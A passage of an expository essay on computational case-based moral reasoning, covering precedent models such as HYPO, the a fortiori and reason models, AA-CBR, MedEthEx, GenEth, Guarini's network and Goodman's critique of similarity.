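This ranking ignores which side the factors favour, so THREAT is equally on point for LAST_RESORT and TRUST. HYPO does use which side each factor favours when it constructs an argument. One side cites the most on-point precedent with the verdict it wants. The other side responds by pointing out differences that help its own position, or by citing a precedent with the opposite verdict. Someone who favours secrecy can reply in TRUST that nobody's trust was at stake in THREAT, but has no reply in LAST_RESORT, because the only difference there makes disclosure more urgent.

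### The a fortiori rule

HYPO presents arguments and leaves the decision to its user. Later researchers used the same idea to define when a precedent settles a new case. Under the a fortiori rule, a precedent forces its verdict on a new case that has every factor that favoured the verdict and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) expresses this as two conditions on sets, which amount to

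For(P) ⊆ For(T) and Against(T) ⊆ Against(P)

P is the precedent and T is the target case. For(P) contains the factors in P that favour the precedent's verdict, and Against(P) contains those that oppose it. For(T) and Against(T) divide the target's factors in the same way.

LAST_RESORT meets both conditions, so THREAT forces disclosure there. TRUST fails the second because `trust_at_stake` opposes disclosure and was absent from THREAT. THREAT therefore leaves open whether the right verdict in TRUST is disclosure or secrecy.

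Under the rule, a precedent can decide a case with a low similarity score and fail to decide one with a high score. If a new case has all of THREAT's factors and ten more in favour of disclosure, its Jaccard score is 3/13, or 0.23, but THREAT still forces disclosure. If a new case has all twenty of a precedent's factors and one opposing factor, the score is 20/21, or 0.95, but the precedent doesn't settle the case. Differences that strengthen the support for the precedent's verdict have no effect under the rule, while a single difference that weakens it prevents the verdict from carrying over.

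When the rule applies, it provides a justification that a similarity score lacks. Anyone who accepts disclosure in THREAT but rejects it in LAST_RESORT must name something the factors leave out or argue that one of them has the wrong label. A score of 0.75 gives them no comparable reason to dispute, and it depends on weights, which the rule doesn't need.

However, the justification depends on how well the factors describe the cases. The factor `serious_threat` applies both to a threat to break someone's arm and to a threat to kill them, so a precedent about a death threat could require disclosure in a case about a threatened broken arm. For this reason, some later models allow factors to have several values. The rule also assumes that a factor always favours the same side, which is doubtful for many moral considerations.

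The larger drawback is that many cases stay undecided. The five factors in the example can be present or absent in 32 combinations. THREAT forces disclosure in only the four where `serious_threat` and `identifiable_victim` are present and `trust_at_stake` is absent, whether or not the other two factors are present. Some of the 28 undecided combinations look easy, such as a serious threat that only disclosure could prevent, with no identifiable victim and no factor in favour of secrecy. If people then decide TRUST in favour of secrecy, that settles another four. Even then, a case with all five factors stays undecided, because `trust_at_stake` distinguishes it from THREAT and `no_other_means` distinguishes it from TRUST.

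A designer could settle more cases by allowing one or two weakening differences. But someone would then have to decide whether damage to trust weakens the argument for disclosure as much as the lack of an identifiable victim does, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

### The reason model

A judge usually gives a reason for a decision, and that reason may not include everything in the winner's favour. The a fortiori rule ignores the judge's reason, but the reason model, which the philosopher John Horty developed from earlier work by Grant Lamond, uses it. Horty (2025) presents the model at length in *The Logic of Precedent*, as an account of how earlier decisions can constrain courts and still leave them free to respond to new situations.

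*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) defines a precedent as a set of factors, a verdict, and a reason, which is a set of factors in the case that all favour the verdict. The decision shows that the reason outweighed all the opposing factors in the case, so the reason, and any larger set that contains it, has priority over every set of those opposing factors. Later decisions must not reverse any priority set by earlier ones.

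Suppose the reason for disclosure in THREAT was `serious_threat` alone. The verdict then means that a serious threat outweighs a promise of secrecy. In a new case, a friend reveals under a promise of secrecy that he plans to attack a crowd, with no particular victim in mind. The a fortiori rule does not decide this case, because `identifiable_victim` is missing. The reason model requires disclosure, because a verdict for secrecy would rank the promise above the threat. With this reason, THREAT settles eight of the 32 combinations instead of four.

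TRUST remains open, but the reason model restricts how people can justify a verdict of secrecy. Giving the promise as their only reason would contradict THREAT. They can give the damage to trust as their reason, with or without the promise, because THREAT doesn't establish how damage to trust compares with a serious threat. The model thus specifies which ways of distinguishing a precedent are available.

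The a fortiori rule is a special case of the reason model in which the reason includes every factor on the winning side. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines the rule this way. A precedent with a shorter reason applies to more cases, much as *Donoghue v Stevenson* does when the snail is described as a foreign body.

Reasons are easier to record in law than in most of ethics because judges write opinions. The engineers' ethics board whose cases SIROCCO uses also writes opinions, but the students who rated the bomb and trolley cases gave only numbers. People who do explain a moral judgement may give a reason they thought of afterwards. When only the verdict is known, the a fortiori rule is safer because it doesn't assume that any part of the winning side would have been enough by itself.

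### Cases as arguments

Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) in 2016. The method gives a verdict on every case. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) describes AA-CBR and then extends it with language models.

The designer first chooses a default verdict, which applies to a case with no factors. The program treats this default and each precedent as an argument. A precedent attacks another argument if it has the opposite verdict and contains all of that argument's factors and at least one more, so it acts as an exception to a more general case. If several such precedents each add factors to the one before, only the one with the fewest factors attacks the argument. The new case attacks every precedent that contains a factor the new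 case lacks, which removes those precedents as irrelevant.

The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are each attacked by an accepted argument, and repeats this step until it can add no more. If the default is accepted, the new case gets the default verdict. Otherwise it gets the opposite one.

In an example from Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, a bank rejected a credit card applicant who had a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and an insufficient income but a long, stable employment record. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The approved case is irrelevant because it contains two factors the new applicant lacks. Only the rejected case is relevant, so the program rejects the application, whichever default the designer chose. The good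 relationship with the bank makes no difference, although it favours approval.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues point out that AA-CBR doesn't take into account which side a factor favours, which is a problem in the confidentiality example. Suppose the default is secrecy and THREAT is the only precedent. LAST_RESORT and TRUST both contain all of THREAT's factors, so THREAT is relevant to both and defeats the default, and the outcome in both is disclosure. The program treats the damage to trust exactly as it treats the lack of other means.

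Suppose Nadia learns of the planned attack on the landlord but never promised to keep it secret. Disclosure is easier to justify here than in THREAT, so the a fortiori rule requires it. But the new case lacks `promise_of_secrecy`, so AA-CBR discards THREAT as irrelevant and returns the default, secrecy. The program therefore recommends that Nadia reveal the secret if she had promised to keep it, but not if she hadn't. Making disclosure the default would avoid this result, but only because the program would then recommend disclosure in every case until somebody added a precedent for secrecy.

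AA-CBR is decisive because it assumes that a precedent applies unless a more detailed one overrides it. This assumption is reasonable if the case base contains the important exceptions. With few precedents, its answer may reflect little more than the default, so a designer who cares about justification would do better to leave the case undecided.

### When precedents conflict

A collection of real decisions will probably contain some that conflict. Di Florio and colleagues give an example with two trade secret cases. In both, the plaintiff took security measures, and people could work out the secret from the product. The first plaintiff won despite having told outsiders the secret. The second plaintiff lost despite having a stronger case, since this plaintiff had told nobody and the defendant had obtained the secret by deception.

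If a third case contains all four of these factors, the a fortiori rule requires a verdict for the plaintiff based on the first case and a verdict for the defendant based on the second. The original reason model can't resolve this conflict, because it assumes that the precedents are consistent. If they aren't, the case base remains inconsistent whatever the court decides, so the model would rule out every decision.

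Horty suggested a weaker requirement, that a new decision should add no new inconsistency, and Canavotto worked out its consequences. One of her examples concerns people who moved abroad and want to pay income tax in their new country. Mr A had a permanent job there but had stayed only a month, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B also had a permanent job and had stayed only a month, but she had a bank account there too, and she won because of her job. The outcomes alone are compatible, since the account made her case stronger than his, but the reasons conflict because the two decisions ranked the job and the short stay in opposite orders.

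Mr C also has a permanent job abroad and has stayed only a month. He has no bank account there and still owns a house in his home country. Canavotto shows that he must lose. The decision against Mr A rules out winning because of a job after so short a stay. Mrs B's victory would support Mr C only if she had faced everything that counts against him, but she didn't own a house in her home country. In general, the weaker requirement forbids a decision if at least one precedent contradicts it and no precedent supports it in this sense.

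Canavotto also proves that at least one verdict is always permitted, however inconsistent the precedents are, so each new case either has a required verdict or can be decided either way. Checking which verdicts are permitted is practical, since her method needs at most 300 comparisons if there are 100 precedents for each side. With CATO's 26 factors, comparing every possible set of factors on one side with every possible set on the other would take about 67 million.

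Sometimes both verdicts are permitted even though each contradicts a precedent. Canavotto suggests preferring the verdict that fewer precedents contradict, provided at least as many support it as support the other. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but it has the same weakness as a vote among nearest neighbours.

Courts have other ways to resolve conflicts. Di Florio and colleagues formalise the principle that the most recent decision of the highest court prevails. A program that follows it must first discard precedents that don't bind the court. Some come from courts with no authority over it. Others have been overruled, meaning a court with the power to do so later decided a relevant case the other way. Others are *per incuriam*, meaning they ignored a binding precedent. If a decision that overrules a precedent is itself *per incuriam*, the old precedent stays in force.

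The main example has six invented precedents for a case before the English High Court, four for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. Two come from county courts, which don't bind the High Court. The Supreme Court overruled a third, and in a fourth, a lower court went against a binding Supreme Court decision. That leaves one precedent for each side. The defendant's comes from the higher court, so the defendant wins, although the plaintiff would win a simple vote among the six by four to two. Two precedents can still tie if they are equally authoritative and were decided at the same time. The work is a logical framework that could support future programs.

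Without such authority, a designer might settle conflicts by majority. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) tested this with AA-CBR on records of 6,172 US defendants, predicting whether each would reoffend within two years. Once the program had reduced the records to yes-or-no features, some people had identical descriptions but different outcomes. Accuracy averaged across various settings was 49.1% when the researchers kept the contradictory cases, 57.3% when they removed them, and 64.1% when they gave each description its most common outcome. Following the majority is a natural way to predict reoffending because whether someone reoffended is a matter of record, but in a moral case base the majority verdict may be mistaken.

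### From courts to machine ethics

Horty and Canavotto have begun to apply the reason model outside law. Canavotto summarises their machine ethics project with Eric Pacuit in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues), the report of a 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. The three researchers want a machine to acquire norms from individual decisions made by different people, in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Canavotto mentions a robot childminder as a possible application.

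Suppose a child is ill on the day before a piano lesson, and one parent lets her skip her practice because of it. Such a robot might record that illness outweighs an approaching lesson, and excuse her without asking the next time this happens. If she is ill before both a lesson and a concert, the concert is a new reason to practise, so the precedent doesn't settle the decision and the robot asks a parent. Neither parent has to write general rules in advance, and the robot asks only when earlier decisions leave the matter open. The large number of undecided cases is easier to accept in this setting, at least while somebody is available to answer.

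The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) funds a related project, AXAIS, led by Horty, the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. They aim to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions, as case-based legal reasoning does. Both project descriptions set out plans, so they provide no evidence yet of how well the reason model handles moral cases.

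Much of what makes a precedent binding in law is also missing in ethics. A High Court judge has to follow the Supreme Court even when she thinks it was wrong, but nobody has to repeat someone else's moral mistake. If a household or hospital gives certain people authority over its decisions, the robot's precedents would bind the robot roughly as a court's do. If the two parents disagreed, Canavotto's requirement would let the robot identify decisions that add no further contradiction. Date and rank would help only if the family agreed that the latest decision counts or that one parent can overrule the other.

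## Can the relevant features be learned from judged cases?

Someone has to choose the weights in a weighted similarity function and say which side each factor favours. Judged cases contain some of this information. If people usually reach one verdict when a feature is present and the other when it is absent, a program can infer that the feature matters and which verdict it favours. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built two programs that learn this way, MedEthEx and GenEth.

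### Eighteen cases from four

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a single type of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Its advice is based on three duties: to prevent harm, to benefit the patient and to respect the patient's autonomy. These are prima facie duties, W. D. Ross's term for obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. Anderson and colleagues thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they wanted to derive a rule from cases on which ethicists agree.

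Each act gets a whole number for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection otherwise likely to kill him. He has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication.

| | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
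| Difference | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The right act is to accept, because the decision is fully autonomous. MedEthEx learns from the differences in the bottom row. Because these come from subtracting one act from the other, the encoding always covers the alternative act, which PATIO, GUEST and TROLLEY mostly leave out.

The program had three other training cases. For each of the four, it also made a negative example by swapping the two acts, which reverses the signs of the differences. It then used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It found four clauses, and one act is preferable to another if the differences satisfy any of them. The numbers in the table are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

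| What the patient refuses | Right act | Difference | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4, −4, +3 | autonomy ≥ 3 |
| Relief from the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0, −2, +2 | harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3, autonomy ≥ −1 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 | harm ≥ 1, autonomy ≥ −2 |
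| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | Try again | 0, +4, −2 | benefit ≥ 3, autonomy ≥ −2 |

In plain terms, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or lose the patient a large benefit. Otherwise the health worker should accept the decision.

Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 combinations. The first clause covers the nine in which the decision is fully autonomous. The second covers two more, the third six, and the fourth the one that remains. Anderson and colleagues take this as support for their approach, but the result depends on which four cases they used. Of the virus and growth cases, one has a benefit too small to justify pressing the patient and the other has one that is large enough. If all four cases had been fully autonomous refusals,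 the program would have learned only to accept the refusal.

Anderson and colleagues say that weights alone could not express how these duties are related, and two of the cases show why. Let h, b and a be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2b > 2a, so h + b must be greater than a. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4h + 4b, so h + b must be less than 0.75a. No positive value of a satisfies both conditions.

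However, this depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored 6 for autonomy instead of 2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would give the right verdict in all 18 cases. Thresholds are less sensitive to the choice of scale, since a clause only checks whether a difference reaches a set level. They also make the advice easier to explain, because the program can trace each clause to the case that produced it and cite that case as a precedent.

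### Starting without a list

Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth as a general tool for ethicists. Unlike MedEthEx, which had its three duties from the start, GenEth begins with no features. An ethicist enters a case, says which act is right, names the relevant features and says how strongly each is present or absent. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the right act, or to minimise it if it is absent. The ethicist then confirms or rejects the duty.

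In one example, a car can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not intervene. Intervening and not intervening differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, by 2. GenEth starts from a principle that ranks every act as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference for each duty until the principle no longer fits the negative example. Here, requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1 is enough.

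In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control, even though doing so scores 2 lower on autonomy. No single set of minimums fits both cases, so the program adds an alternative clause that requires only an improvement of 1 in staying in lane.

After six cases the principle has five clauses. Three of them make an act preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane, on preventing a collision or on preventing harm to people. A fourth favours keeping to the speed limit unless this makes harm more likely, as it might if the driver is rushing someone to hospital. The fifth covers cases like the first, in which the driver is doing nothing wrong.

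The clause about staying in lane sets no limit on harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control satisfies this clause because it is better for staying in lane, while leaving the driver alone satisfies another clause because it is better for preventing harm. In GenEth's format, two acts are equally good if each is preferable to the other, so under this principle staying in lane is as good as missing the pedestrian.

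Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the principle. A single case like this one would correct the error. GenEth can suggest kinds of cases to add, but a person still has to think to include the pedestrian.

### When identical cases get different verdicts

GenEth can also detect that its vocabulary is too small. Two cases with identical encodings must have the same right act, so if their verdicts differ, something is wrong. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* gives the example of a system that reminds a patient to take medication. If the patient doesn't take it, the system can either notify an overseer or do nothing.

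In the first case, missing the dose would harm the patient, so the system should notify. In the second, the medication would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, and the patient doesn't want it, so the system should do nothing. The ethicist enters benefit as a feature. Since the right act lacks the benefit, GenEth infers a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist rejects. The right act now has no feature in its favour, which the program does not allow, so it prompts the ethicist for another. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

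Two later cases clash with the second case. The numbers in the table are the differences between notifying and doing nothing at the time of each clash.

| Case | Benefit | Autonomy | Right act | How the ethicist resolved the clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight benefit, patient refuses | +2 | −2 | Do nothing | |
| Large benefit, patient refuses | +2 | −2 | Notify | Wider range for benefit, making the difference +4 |
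| Slight benefit, patient does not respond | +2 | −2 | Notify | New feature, interaction, with a difference of +2 |

The large benefit needed only a finer scale. The silent patient needed a feature that nobody had thought of, because an overseer should know when a patient has stopped responding. The ethicist could also have decided that one of the verdicts was mistaken. GenEth can't determine which of these remedies is right.

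This leaves open which predicate to add. Without their last predicates, the bomb cases PATIO and GUEST would have the same encoding but opposite verdicts, so GenEth would report a clash. An ethicist could resolve it by adding `death_as_means` or `act_moves_victim`, but the colour of the guest's shirt would work equally well if it differed between the two cases.

Many missing features never cause a clash. If the encodings in a case base also record irrelevant details such as the weather, few pairs of cases will match exactly, so few can clash. GenEth reduces this problem by accepting only features that an ethicist considers relevant. Even then, a missing feature stays hidden until somebody enters two cases that are otherwise alike but have different verdicts because of it.

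### Testing the principles on ethicists

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists choose the right act in a set of dilemmas, and the program passes if enough of its choices match theirs. The dilemmas came from four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They describe 28 questions in each domain, but five ethicists gave 140 answers altogether, so each must have answered 28 questions in total.

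The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%). All five agreed with it in 17 dilemmas, and a majority did in the other 11. This is a good result for principles derived from so few cases, but there are reasons to discount it.

One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 95 times out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which the program was bound to answer as the project's ethicist had. Outside ethicists' agreement on those confirms that the project chose uncontroversial verdicts, but only the other 40% test whether the principles extend to new cases. In assisted driving, for example, six of the eight questions were the training cases, and the two new ones were close variations on them, such as a driver who is only slightly over the speed limit.

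Ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering a refused treatment, which is MedEthEx's dilemma. Anderson and Anderson respond that people are less likely to want a machine to decide such a sensitive question. That seems right, but MedEthEx's tidy rule for 18 combinations still covers the domain with the most disagreement.

They expect agreement to improve if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. It probably would, because the new wording would direct the ethicists to the features the program uses. A harder test would be to give the ethicists ordinary stories, with irrelevant details and no hint about what matters, and have someone else encode the same stories for the program.

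### A similarity space as a by-product

The clauses in MedEthEx and GenEth are easy to read. The philosopher Marcello Guarini instead trained an artificial neural network. Training adjusts the connections between the network's units until its outputs fit the examples. In each of Guarini's cases, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with some motive or consequence, such as revenge or saving many innocent people. The network receives the case one phrase at a time and classifies it as permissible or impermissible. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Training went much faster when the network had to classify each partial description as well as the whole case.

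The network has 24 hidden units between its input and output. Their values form the network's own encoding of a case, so each case is a point in a 24-dimensional space. The arrangement of cases in this space is a by-product of learning the verdicts, since the network was not given any information about which cases were similar.

Guarini considered two cases from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In one, kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys (for nine months, in Guarini's version). In the other, a woman is pregnant as a result of rape. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, the woman may have an abortion. Some people object that disconnecting yourself is letting someone die, while abortion is killing. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, and to forbid killing for the same purpose.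 It gave those verdicts in all 33 test cases of each kind.

In the internal space, however, one of the killings lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. According to Guarini, escaping the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden units, but the connections from the hidden units to the output reverse this. He suggests that something similar may happen in people. Someone who judges an act impermissible but finds it similar to permissible ones has a reason to reconsider, which is how Thomson's argument is supposed to work.

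This idea is attractive, but it depends on how Guarini measured distance. He used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group of points spreads in each direction. The same killing falls among the impermissible cases when the cases are compared only along the direction in which they vary most. Guarini accepts that another measure might be better, and says he knows of no evidence about which measure fits human judgments of ethical situations.

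He also tested features separately. The network output "impermissible" when the input was only that Jill kills Jack, and "permissible" when he replaced the verb with a blank and kept the escape from an imposed burden. He concludes that each feature still counts in the same direction even when the other outweighs it, contrary to a strong form of particularism on which only the whole combination counts.

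Guarini supports this with three cases about people trapped in a cave by a man stuck in the entrance. In the first, they can escape only by killing him. In the second, they have to seriously wound him, and in the third, they only have to ask him to make an effort. Guarini argues that killing is more like wounding than like asking, even for someone who would permit all three. If so, killing still counts against the act in the first case, although saving the others outweighs it.

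The cave cases also show a limit of learning from verdicts. If the verdict is "permissible" in all three, the verdicts alone give a program no basis for distinguishing killing the man from asking him to move. To learn the difference, the program would need people to judge which cases are more alike or how hard each decision was.

Guarini says that the network learns only about features someone has supplied. In his example, Jack rapes Jill and Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions share no stated feature, but a person who understands autonomy can see that both acts violate it. He considers adding a second system that would detect autonomy and pass that feature to the network, but the network would then need further training on cases that mention it. He notes that retraining a network on all its cases takes time, whereas a person who learns a new concept may suddenly see many old cases differently.

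### Learning which precedents are relevant

AA-CBR, the argumentation method in which more detailed precedents act as exceptions, requires cases to be described by yes-or-no features. Many records contain numbers instead, such as a defendant's age. Paulino-Passos and Toni use a decision tree to convert these numbers. A decision tree predicts an outcome from the answers to a series of questions, which are selected during training to best separate the outcomes. Each question then becomes a feature for AA-CBR.

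In their small example, the tree asks whether a defendant is at most 21 and has at most three previous offences. The five defendants then have these features:

| Age | Previous offences | Reoffended | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | Yes | at most 21, at most 3 |
| 19 | 1 | No | at most 21, at most 3 |
| 30 | 1 | No | at most 3 |
| 19 | 10 | Yes | at most 21 |
| 35 | 7 | Yes | none |

The first two defendants now have the same description but different outcomes, even though their original records differ. GenEth would ask someone to explain this conflict, whereas Paulino-Passos and Toni resolve such conflicts automatically. Keeping the most common outcome worked best.

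The features also determine which precedents are relevant, because a precedent is relevant only if the new case has all its features. The 35-year-old has none, so he is a relevant precedent for everybody. If the questions were reversed, to ask whether a defendant was over 21 and had more than three offences, the 35-year-old would have both features and be relevant only to people who also had both. Reversing the questions wouldn't change the tree's predictions, but it might change AA-CBR's.

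Paulino-Passos and Toni report that their method is about as accurate as decision trees on two datasets, one about reoffending and one of simulated claims for a welfare benefit, and that it produces smaller models, which may be easier to explain. They didn't test it on moral cases, where it would raise a further problem, because the tree is built from whichever features predict the outcome. The reoffending data include race, which the researchers left out of most of their experiments because it is a protected characteristic. If a program were trained on biased verdicts, race might well help predict them, and nothing in the training procedure would mark it as a feature that ought not to count.

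### Asking people what matters

Another way to find relevant features is to ask people who know the subject. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose this for deciding how an AI system should answer difficult requests. Their cases are questions someone might ask the system, and a verdict is a judgment about which kinds of answer are appropriate.

They tried the first steps on legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and shows advertisements asks what legal strategy to adopt. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which of five kinds of response were appropriate and what their choice depended on. The five kinds included a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. For the game company, the considerations included where it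 operates, whether any users are minors, and whether the advertisers also collect data.

Feng and colleagues call these considerations dimensions. They had the language model GPT-4 write new versions of a case that differ from each other in one dimension. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data separately, or collect data and share it with the company. Members of the public then rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and can edit the cases.

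These variations could provide a check on the experts. If people give the same ratings whether or not the advertisers collect data, that dimension probably matters little for this question. But all three published versions also ask specifically about privacy and user consent, which the original question doesn't mention, and this might change which response seems appropriate. Public editing could correct such differences if people notice them.

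*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this approach with the way courts use precedent. Caputo finds the approach promising because people can agree on particular cases while disagreeing about principles. His main objection is that it cannot identify any relevant dimension beyond those the experts choose. Groups not represented among the experts therefore have no influence on which differences the public judges, and he thinks this undermines the pluralism the approach is meant to support. Caputo has since begun working with the team.

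Caputo also objects that nobody can fully predict or oversee how a model will extend the stored cases to a new one. When a court extends a precedent in a way the public rejects, a legislature can often pass a law to correct it, but case repositories have no equivalent. He wants the public to deliberate about which similarities should count, as well as about individual verdicts.

He proposes replacing the experts with a public process that selects principles, such as fairness. A language model would then generate cases that might or might not be examples of fairness, and people would judge them. This would involve more people but lose the experts' knowledge. For example, most game players don't know that a company's legal position depends on which state it operates in. The model would also determine which details vary, so its training data could narrow the range of cases much as the experts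 did. Letting the public add dimensions to the experts' list might work better.

When Caputo drafted the essay in 2024, nobody had used a case repository to train a language model. The proposal shows how to collect features and verdicts, but neither work provides evidence that a model guided by the cases would make better decisions.

### What people still supply

All these methods take some of the work away from the person who encodes the cases, but they take different parts of it.

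| Method | What people supply | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Three duties, their levels in each case, verdicts | Thresholds and how they combine |
| GenEth | Features and levels as cases require them, verdicts | Thresholds, how they combine, and the direction of each duty, subject to confirmation |
| Guarini's network | The phrases that describe a case, verdicts | Connection weights and a similarity space |
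| Paulino-Passos and Toni's method | Columns of data, recorded outcomes | Which columns to use and where to divide them |
| Feng and colleagues' repository | Dimensions, ratings of responses | Nothing yet |

In every row, people supply the candidate features. Judged moral cases are scarce, which makes it difficult to avoid this choice by giving the program a very long list and letting it discard whatever is irrelevant. Suppose the list contains a hundred irrelevant yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be present or absent in any case. With four judged cases, each feature has a one in eight chance of separating the two verdicts perfectly, so about a dozen of the hundred would look decisive. With twenty judged cases, the chance falls to about one in 500,000, and probably none would. MedEthEx could learn from four cases because someone had already reduced the candidates to three.

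A longer list therefore requires more verdicts, which also have to come from people. Anderson and Anderson use only cases on which ethicists agree, and think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. This keeps controversial verdicts out of the training data, but leaves the program without guidance on the cases where people most want advice. Guarini had to choose a side on disputed cases to train his network. Someone persuaded by Thomson would label the killings to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and the same network, trained on the same descriptions with those labels, would presumably learn a different similarity space.

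## What makes a feature ethically relevant, and can a fixed list capture it?

Even programs that learn from verdicts choose among candidate features that people have supplied. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argues in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", that nobody can tell which things are alike until somebody has decided which features count. If he is right, a designer can't find the right candidates by looking for what similar cases have in common.

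### Alike in what respect?

Goodman tries several definitions of similarity. If two things are similar whenever they share any property, everything is similar to everything else. If they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. Under a third definition, one pair is more similar than another if it has more properties in common. This is closer to what Jaccard and Dice measure, but Goodman argues that every pair of things has the same number of properties in common.

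Importance depends on who is comparing and why, so counting only the important properties can give different results for different people. At an airport check-in desk, an onlooker may notice the shape and colour of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about their destination. Goodman also imagines three glasses, two with a colourless liquid and one with a bright red liquid. The colourless two look most alike, but one contains water and the other hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group it with the water.

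Stating the respect in which two cases are similar removes the ambiguity, but then the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that PATIO and TROLLEY are similar in that the death is a side effect just means that the death is a side effect in both.

The demand to treat like cases alike has the same gap. Goodman notes that someone told to "do again what you just did" can reasonably reply "do what again?", since the same motion could be described as swatting a fly or as a movement in a dance. Someone who has to follow precedent can ask the same question. In PATIO, advising against throwing the bomb repeats the verdict on the other case with a restaurant bomb, while advising in favour repeats the verdict on the other case where the death was a side effect.

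The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner took this criticism seriously in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) but still defended similarity. They argued that the respects in which people compare two things aren't arbitrary, because the process of comparison helps to determine them. They cite an experiment in which people judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more alike in the context of pets than with no context. They also cite evidence that novices sort physics problems by surface features and experts by the underlying principles. If such shifts are systematic, psychologists can study and predict them. This is a good defence of similarity as a topic in psychology, but it helps less with a moral case base, where the designer also needs to know which respects people ought to use.

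### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved a version of Goodman's claim about counting, now known as the ugly duckling theorem. It implies that a duckling and a swan have as much in common as two swans do, unless some predicates count for more than others.

The three running cases show why. The theorem treats two predicates as the same if they are true of exactly the same cases. A predicate can be true or false of each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 distinct predicates.

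| True of | Example |
|---|---|
| No case | `hospital` |
| PATIO only | `bomb_thrown` |
| GUEST only | `death_as_means` |
| TROLLEY only | `railway` |
| PATIO and GUEST | `bomb` |
| PATIO and TROLLEY | `death_side_effect` |
| GUEST and TROLLEY | `no_bomb_thrown` |
| All three | `many_threatened` |

All three cases share `many_threatened`. PATIO and GUEST also share `bomb`, PATIO and TROLLEY share `death_side_effect`, and GUEST and TROLLEY share `no_bomb_thrown`. Each case has four predicates and every pair shares exactly two, so every pair has a Jaccard score of 2/6, or 0.33.

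If there are n cases, a predicate that two of them share must be true of both, but it can be true or false of each of the other n − 2. Any two cases therefore share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. Goodman gets the same number, although he counts only seven predicates for three things because he leaves out the one that is true of nothing.

The earlier scores of 0.71 for PATIO and GUEST and 0.50 for PATIO and TROLLEY therefore depend on which predicates the encoder chose. The nine predicates cover only five of the eight possibilities, some more than once. For example, `restaurant` and `bomb` are both true of PATIO and GUEST only. If each of the five possibilities counts once, PATIO scores 0.50 against both precedents. GUEST scored higher only because the encoder used two predicates for the setting.

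`no_bomb_thrown` seems to be an artificial predicate that no sensible encoder would include, since it is equally true of a wedding and a chess match. But leaving it out requires a standard for deciding which predicates to count, and the theorem shows that the number of shared predicates can't provide one.

### One predicate or three

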